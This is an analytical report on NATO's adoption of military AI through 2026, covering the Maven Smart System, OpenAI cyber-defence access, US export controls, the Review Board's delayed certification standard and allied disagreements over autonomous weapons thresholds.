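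The Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NCIA confirmed that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. A separate board cleared it to run on NATO's classified network, for missions as well as exercises. Wider use in subordinate headquarters is still to come.

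Maven can work with any AI model. The Joint Warfare Centre gives models from France's Mistral and America's Meta as examples, and says NATO plans to add more. The centre, which runs large command exercises, used Maven in Steadfast Deterrence 2026 to automate the writing of exercise scripts and the opposing side's responses. This use is helpful and carries little risk, because a poor suggestion spoils part of an exercise and harms nobody. Outsiders can learn little from it about how well Maven would support decisions in a war, and NATO's announcement contains no figures on accuracy or time saved.

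Maven took roughly 21 months to go from requirement to full technical capability. That is within the general limit of 24 months, although NATO bought Maven before leaders set the limit. The purchase was also unusually easy because American forces were already using Maven, the supplier was large and experienced, and NATO was buying for its own headquarters. A start-up would find it much harder to sell an untried product to several national armies.

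### The Ankara declaration and OpenAI's models

In the Ankara declaration, published on 8 July 2026, NATO leaders wrote that they were "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud", meaning shared computing and data storage for military operations. Four years earlier they had covered AI under a general category. This time they named it, though the declaration had only six paragraphs. They did not explain which models count as powerful, how much they would spend or who would run the cloud. Because they described work in progress, it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise.

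In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the company was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, and an AI agent that rereads the same code many times uses them up quickly. The figure suggests serious use, but it doesn't measure how much safer NATO's networks have become.

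Access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders doing authorised work such as reviewing code and testing repairs. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, described how two EU cybersecurity bodies used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The results give some idea of the value, as the software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as real. NATO's results could be better or worse because its networks and software are different. Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise also used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge.

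### Does the edge depend on Washington?

The main objection to this approach is that Allies are building their edge on technology that American companies own and the American government can withhold. The Trump administration did so in June 2026, shortly before NATO's Ankara summit, when it imposed export controls on the most cyber-capable models from the American AI company Anthropic and banned foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had to shut the models down worldwide for 18 days, until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*.

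These frontier models were among the most capable available. During a government test, one of them, Claude Mythos, had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. European governments wanted to use it to find flaws in their own systems, but at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate the model. The White House also restricted OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved American firms. Leaders left the dispute out of the Ankara declaration. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former leader of NATO's cyber policy, had predicted this, saying that Allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus.

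Defenders of the current approach can point to how quickly access improved. In June, Anthropic extended its access programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By November, NATO and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland had access to OpenAI's programme. American officials also tried to reassure allies. A State Department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", and Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to tell Allies in Ankara that the United States would not alienate them over access. Neither statement guarantees access to a particular model, and the United States, which lifted its controls after 18 days, could impose them again.

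NATO can also reduce its dependence by keeping alternatives available. One aim of the Alliance Digital Strategy is to avoid being locked in to a single supplier. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said in OpenAI's announcement, as Zorz reported, that the agency would use what it learned from the company's models to "evaluate competing solutions". Maven can also run Mistral's models, and the German defence company Helsing is working with Mistral on military AI. But replacing Maven would be much harder than changing the model inside it, because NATO would have to move data, retrain staff and obtain new security approval.

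The objection seems strongest for cyber defence. A year-old model may still summarise reports well, but it could miss a software flaw that an attacker's newer model finds. A model running on NATO's own computers would also probably keep working through a dispute that cut off an online service. Still, refusing American models would leave European defenders weaker now in exchange for independence later. Using them while paying for alternatives looks better, provided that Allies do pay for the alternatives.

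### Uneven adoption and slow sharing of data

Another objection is that NATO's plans do little for armies that are slow to buy new technology. The digital strategy mostly advises member states, the Scale-Up Package relies heavily on voluntary action, and the 24-month limit has exceptions. Even governments that want to take part can move slowly. Canada first said in 2023 that it intended to join the Innovation Fund but did not join until late 2026. If the most advanced forces adopt AI quickly and the rest do not, the alliance may become more capable on average while its armies find it harder to fight together.

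Shephard Media's *Ukraine and NATO look to industry to boost capability plans* reported that the alliance's industry and innovation chief acknowledged challenges in carrying out the Rapid Adoption Action Plan. In UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, another official insisted that the 24-month goal was achievable because the plan removes barriers and encourages governments to set aside money for innovation. NATO's purchase of Maven supports the claim that the alliance can buy quickly for itself. Evidence about the 32 national procurement systems will take longer, since the first 24 months end in June 2027.

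Security rules are another obstacle, particularly to sharing data. In their 2023 Implementation Strategy, Allies listed security accreditation, the process of approving a system to handle sensitive information, among the procedures NATO needed to redesign or keep reforming. In 2026 they again called for it to be adapted. The delay causes problems for AI, because a model trained on one country's data may fail elsewhere, and an approved version may be out of date by the time troops receive it.

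The rules exist for good reasons, however. Drone footage can reveal where an army flies and what its cameras can see, and a spy who got into a shared collection could learn this about many armies at once. NATO's answer is to leave data under national control, label it consistently and let users see only what they are authorised to see. Maven's accreditation shows that an AI platform can get through the process, but it does not oblige any Ally to put its best data on the platform. Under the Implementation Strategy, sharing still depends on each community's "willingness to share".

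## What became of the promise of responsible use?

NATO gave the work on responsible use to a committee, the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with no fund or accelerator to support it. Defence ministers agreed to create the board on 13 October 2022, and its first task was to turn the six principles for AI into a certification standard. Four years later, NATO's public timeline still shows no finished standard.

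### The Review Board and its standard

Each Ally nominates one member of the Board, who may come from government, academia, a company or civil society. According to NATO, participants in the Board's first meeting, on 7 February 2023, included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts. Finland and Sweden also sent representatives, although neither had joined the alliance yet.

In the Board's founding summary, NATO describes the planned standard as a "process standard", which suggests that an assessor would look at how a team built and tested a system. For drone software that flags military vehicles, this might mean checking that the army recorded where it meant to use the software, tested it under those conditions and made someone responsible for switching it off. A product standard would instead set a required result, such as the maximum share of civilian vehicles the software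 may flag by mistake. Checking the process suits software that changes with every update, but a team could follow every step and still field a system that makes too many errors.

NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies must comply with the standard "once issued". The people who run their AI projects must also periodically assess them against the principles. Self-assessment is quick and cheap, but these people want their projects to go ahead. National armies can choose whether to use the Board's tools. The Board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", so its mandate includes concern for the technological edge.

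NATO planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023. Its timeline of innovation policy records the start of the work but not its completion. Academic accounts don't settle whether the standard was finished. In *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) wrote in one passage that the Board was to begin work on a certification standard, and in another that a "Responsible AI User certification" already backed the AI strategy. The second passage may refer to training users rather than approving systems. The standard is probably unfinished, though NATO could be using it internally without announcing it.

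The Board's work has produced at least one practical tool. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said his team had developed a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit with NATO, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. The toolkit is an interactive checklist that guides officials through the relevant laws, ethics and good practice. The Pentagon put its version online, but NATO's, which follows the alliance's six principles, is not public.

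Johnson also explained how such tools could help armies. If two countries certify AI in similar ways, one may be able to accept a model the other has approved without repeating the whole process. Responsible use would then save time and let Allies connect their systems sooner.

Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* reported that Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said the Board exists to ensure that the principles are not just theoretical. That may well be true inside NATO, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the toolkit, the standard or an example of a project that changed because of the Board.

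Allies have made more progress on the part of the promise that was new in Madrid, extending principles of responsible use beyond AI. According to Herzog and Kunertova, by April 2024 NATO had published codes for four of the nine technology areas: AI, autonomous systems, quantum technologies, and biotechnology and human enhancement. The AI code predates the Strategic Concept.

### The revised AI Strategy of July 2024

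At their Washington summit in July 2024, NATO leaders endorsed an AI strategy that had been revised mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. In the published summary, NATO notes that such systems can produce these at "near-limitless volume" and that people find it increasingly hard to tell them from human work. Allies call it vital to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible.

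In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation from NATO headquarters two months before the summit, Nguyen (2024) described the revision as focused on "accelerating responsible adoption". By then the Board's own standard was already late, and Nguyen also warned that the technology was developing faster than rules and standards, and faster than organisations could adopt it.

The four aims of 2021 changed little. Allies updated the list of outcomes they wanted and extended it from six to nine:

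- more uses of AI in NATO's own bodies, in keeping with the principles
- measurable steps to bring AI into national forces through NATO's defence planning
- a workforce that is ready for AI
- standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible adoption
- a better understanding of AI, including how adversaries might use it
- the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI
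- growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance
- more influence on international norms for military AI
- measures to deal with AI's convergence with other emerging technologies

The outcomes on standards, testing and norms support responsible use most directly. The published list contains no deadlines or numerical targets, so even a very small increase in the range of assessment templates would satisfy the outcome on templates.

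The testing plan, which NATO calls "Testing, Evaluation, Verification & Validation", has the most potential to change what armies do. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Software that meets a specification written for summer could still fail validation by an army that fights in snow. Allies want test facilities to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles under a variety of conditions.

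Allies intend to use DIANA's test centres, which numbered 182 in 28 countries by March 2024. But they acknowledge that NATO first needs a better understanding of what these centres and other available testers, AI safety bodies and certification services can do. The next step would be a "baseline recommendation" on good practice, which armies could decline to follow. In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems. This is progress on testing, though it is unclear from NATO's timeline whether the campaign covered the principles of responsible use.

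Allies' concerns about disinformation also changed. In 2021 they worried that hostile actors would make the public distrust military AI, and in 2024 that these actors would use AI in information operations that might affect elections, divide the alliance and demoralise societies and armed forces during a conflict. They also mention attacks that exploit gender. They describe the threat much more specifically than the remedies, which are strategic foresight, scenario planning and the use of NATO's influence on international norms.

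The published summary of the revised AI strategy builds on the 2021 strategy and does not mention the Strategic Concept. Similarly, when ministers created the Review Board, NATO's announcement cited the Strategic Concept as the reason for its digital transformation vision but connected the Board to the 2021 principles. Officials therefore seem to have based their work on responsible use mainly on the AI strategy, with the Strategic Concept as political support. The summary's omission is only weak evidence for this, since the full revised strategy may cite the Strategic Concept.

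### From "commit to" to "with consideration for"

Allies have described their duty to follow the principles in several ways since 2021.

| Date | Text | Wording | Subject of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | AI strategy | "commit to ensuring" that AI is "in accordance with" the principles | AI that Allies and NATO develop or consider deploying |
| June 2022 | Strategic Concept | "commit to" | Emerging technologies in general |
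| July 2024 | Revised AI strategy | "in accordance with" | NATO's adoption of AI |
| January 2026 | Alliance Digital Strategy, on its background | "adhering to" | Priorities for digital transformation |
| January 2026 | Alliance Digital Strategy, on data and AI | "with consideration for" | AI in NATO's digital services |
| July 2026 | Ankara declaration | No mention | – |

The promise seems to weaken from the top of the table to the bottom. "With consideration for" is weaker than "in accordance with", because an official can consider a principle and then decide that something else matters more. NATO chose the weaker wording for AI itself.

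Yet the same document also contains "adhering to", and Allies are unlikely to have meant to both strengthen and weaken their duty within a few pages. Different officials may have drafted the two passages, or a drafter may have wanted to avoid repetition. Allies had already used "in accordance with" in 2021, so its use in 2024 did not strengthen the commitment either. None of these texts sets a penalty for ignoring the principles, and the 2021 commitment still stands.

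The omission of responsible use from the Ankara declaration also needs careful interpretation. Leaders had left it out of the *Madrid Summit Declaration* too, on the same day they promised it in the Strategic Concept. In November 2026 NATO's website still repeated the promise.

The wording suggests only that Allies now mention speed more readily than restraint. A NATO decision to delay or reject a useful system for failing the principles would be much better evidence of how seriously it takes them. NATO's public descriptions of the Board's work include no such decision.

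### The split between Washington and Europe

In a November brief for ICDS (2026), Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argued that Allies no longer agree on the ideas behind the principles. The United States once led efforts to set international norms on military AI, and European governments assumed that the American weapons they bought would comply with the agreed principles. According to the brief, competition with China then led the second Trump administration to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. The United States now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about whether AI is safe, transparent and accountable.

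The three researchers cite the Pentagon's new AI strategy and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The memorandum supports much of their account. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that it orders faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies and revokes certain Biden-era restrictions. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the Biden memorandum that Trump's replaces as outdated and as burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The Pentagon had planned to build the Biden memorandum into its Responsible AI Toolkit, the model for NATO's version.

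The memorandum itself does not abandon responsible use entirely. Two of the four parts of its framework are assurance and accountability. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that these will become requirements in government contracts. The memorandum also says that the use of AI must be consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls this "lip service". A more neutral analysis in Small Wars Journal says the administration is trying to speed up adoption and enforce accountability at the same time, on the assumption that safety checks can run alongside deployment instead of coming before it.

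Washington argues for speed on the grounds that delay is harmful. The memorandum directs agencies to close the gap between the frontier models sold to the public and those that national security staff can use. Small Wars Journal took this as a tacit admission that secrecy rules and slow purchasing had left soldiers behind civilian users. An army that spends a year testing a new system keeps using the old one, which may miss more threats or make more mistakes. Herzog and Kunertova thought that Russia and China were unlikely to accept similar constraints, and that being among the first to publish such principles might therefore make NATO somewhat less effective militarily.

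*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an AI assistant for a submarine crew looking through a periscope. The software cannot decide whether a boat is military or civilian. A heat map shows the crew which part of the image raised the score for "military", and it turns out to be a harpoon on a fishing boat. The scenario is invented, not a trial at sea, but it shows how a safeguard can prevent a terrible mistake while delaying the crew by a few seconds. Months of testing before deployment, however, do conflict with the need for speed.

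The two sides are closer than the contrast suggests. ICDS itself wants Europeans to speed up their use of military AI, provided they do so coherently and safely. NATO's six principles also resemble the five that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, as Anneken and colleagues pointed out. Europeans themselves broadly share the idea of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons but apply it differently, as the title of the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) indicates.

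The split would most damage the mutual recognition that Johnson hoped for. If European governments stop trusting American assurance, they will have to retest American systems themselves or accept them on faith. The coming revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which the June memorandum ordered, should reveal more about American intentions than the memorandum's general language does.

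### Voluntary principles and autonomous weapons

Herzog and Kunertova pointed out that NATO has "neither the capacity nor mandate" to monitor how members adopt technology or to make them comply with its standards. This weakness would remain even if Allies agreed on everything else, because compliance depends on national authorities. The principles may still help NATO win over engineers who dislike defence work, which was one reason for publishing them. But if some members openly ignore the principles, the alliance as a whole loses credibility.

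Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, objected more specifically that the six principles are "principles, not thresholds". Each state decides for itself when a human must approve an attack, which becomes a problem when several Allies share a kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to destroying it. Suppose one Ally requires a person to authorise every strike, another lets machines strike on their own inside an approved area, and a third treats the same strike as routine self-defence. Nobody has settled whose rule applies when their systems share a network and act within seconds.

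It is also unclear who would answer for a wrongful strike. Oktenli names three candidates: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, and the commander who configured the network. A cautious Ally might learn only afterwards that it had helped carry out an attack its own rules forbid.

Oktenli cites two documents as evidence that national positions differ. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control, while a Pentagon directive permits such weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The parties that signed the German agreement no longer govern together, so it may not reflect Germany's current policy. The difference in vocabulary is better evidence, since NATO expert bodies have worked with the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects.

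NATO can respond to such criticism that its principles are a baseline resting on existing ethical, legal and policy commitments, so they need no enforcement system of their own. The law of armed conflict already binds every Ally, and national courts and military justice systems enforce it. On this view, the principles only have to bring national approaches close enough for interoperability.

This is a good answer to the complaint about enforcement. Allies never gave NATO the power to police their armies, and a stricter code that some governments refused to sign would probably achieve less. But it doesn't address Oktenli's point. Two national rules can both be lawful and still conflict, and closer interoperability makes the conflict more likely because both rules then apply in the same operation. Allies have long fought together under different national restrictions, but commanders usually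 had time to ask which ones applied, and autonomous systems act too fast for that.

Oktenli concedes that this is not yet a crisis, and proposes a remedy that would not require Allies to agree on one rule. Each state would declare a machine-readable threshold before joining a shared system. The system would apply the strictest threshold by default and record which one it used, and Allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. Applying the strictest threshold could slow everyone down, which Washington would surely dislike. But NATO could make declaring a threshold another condition for joining its federated networks.
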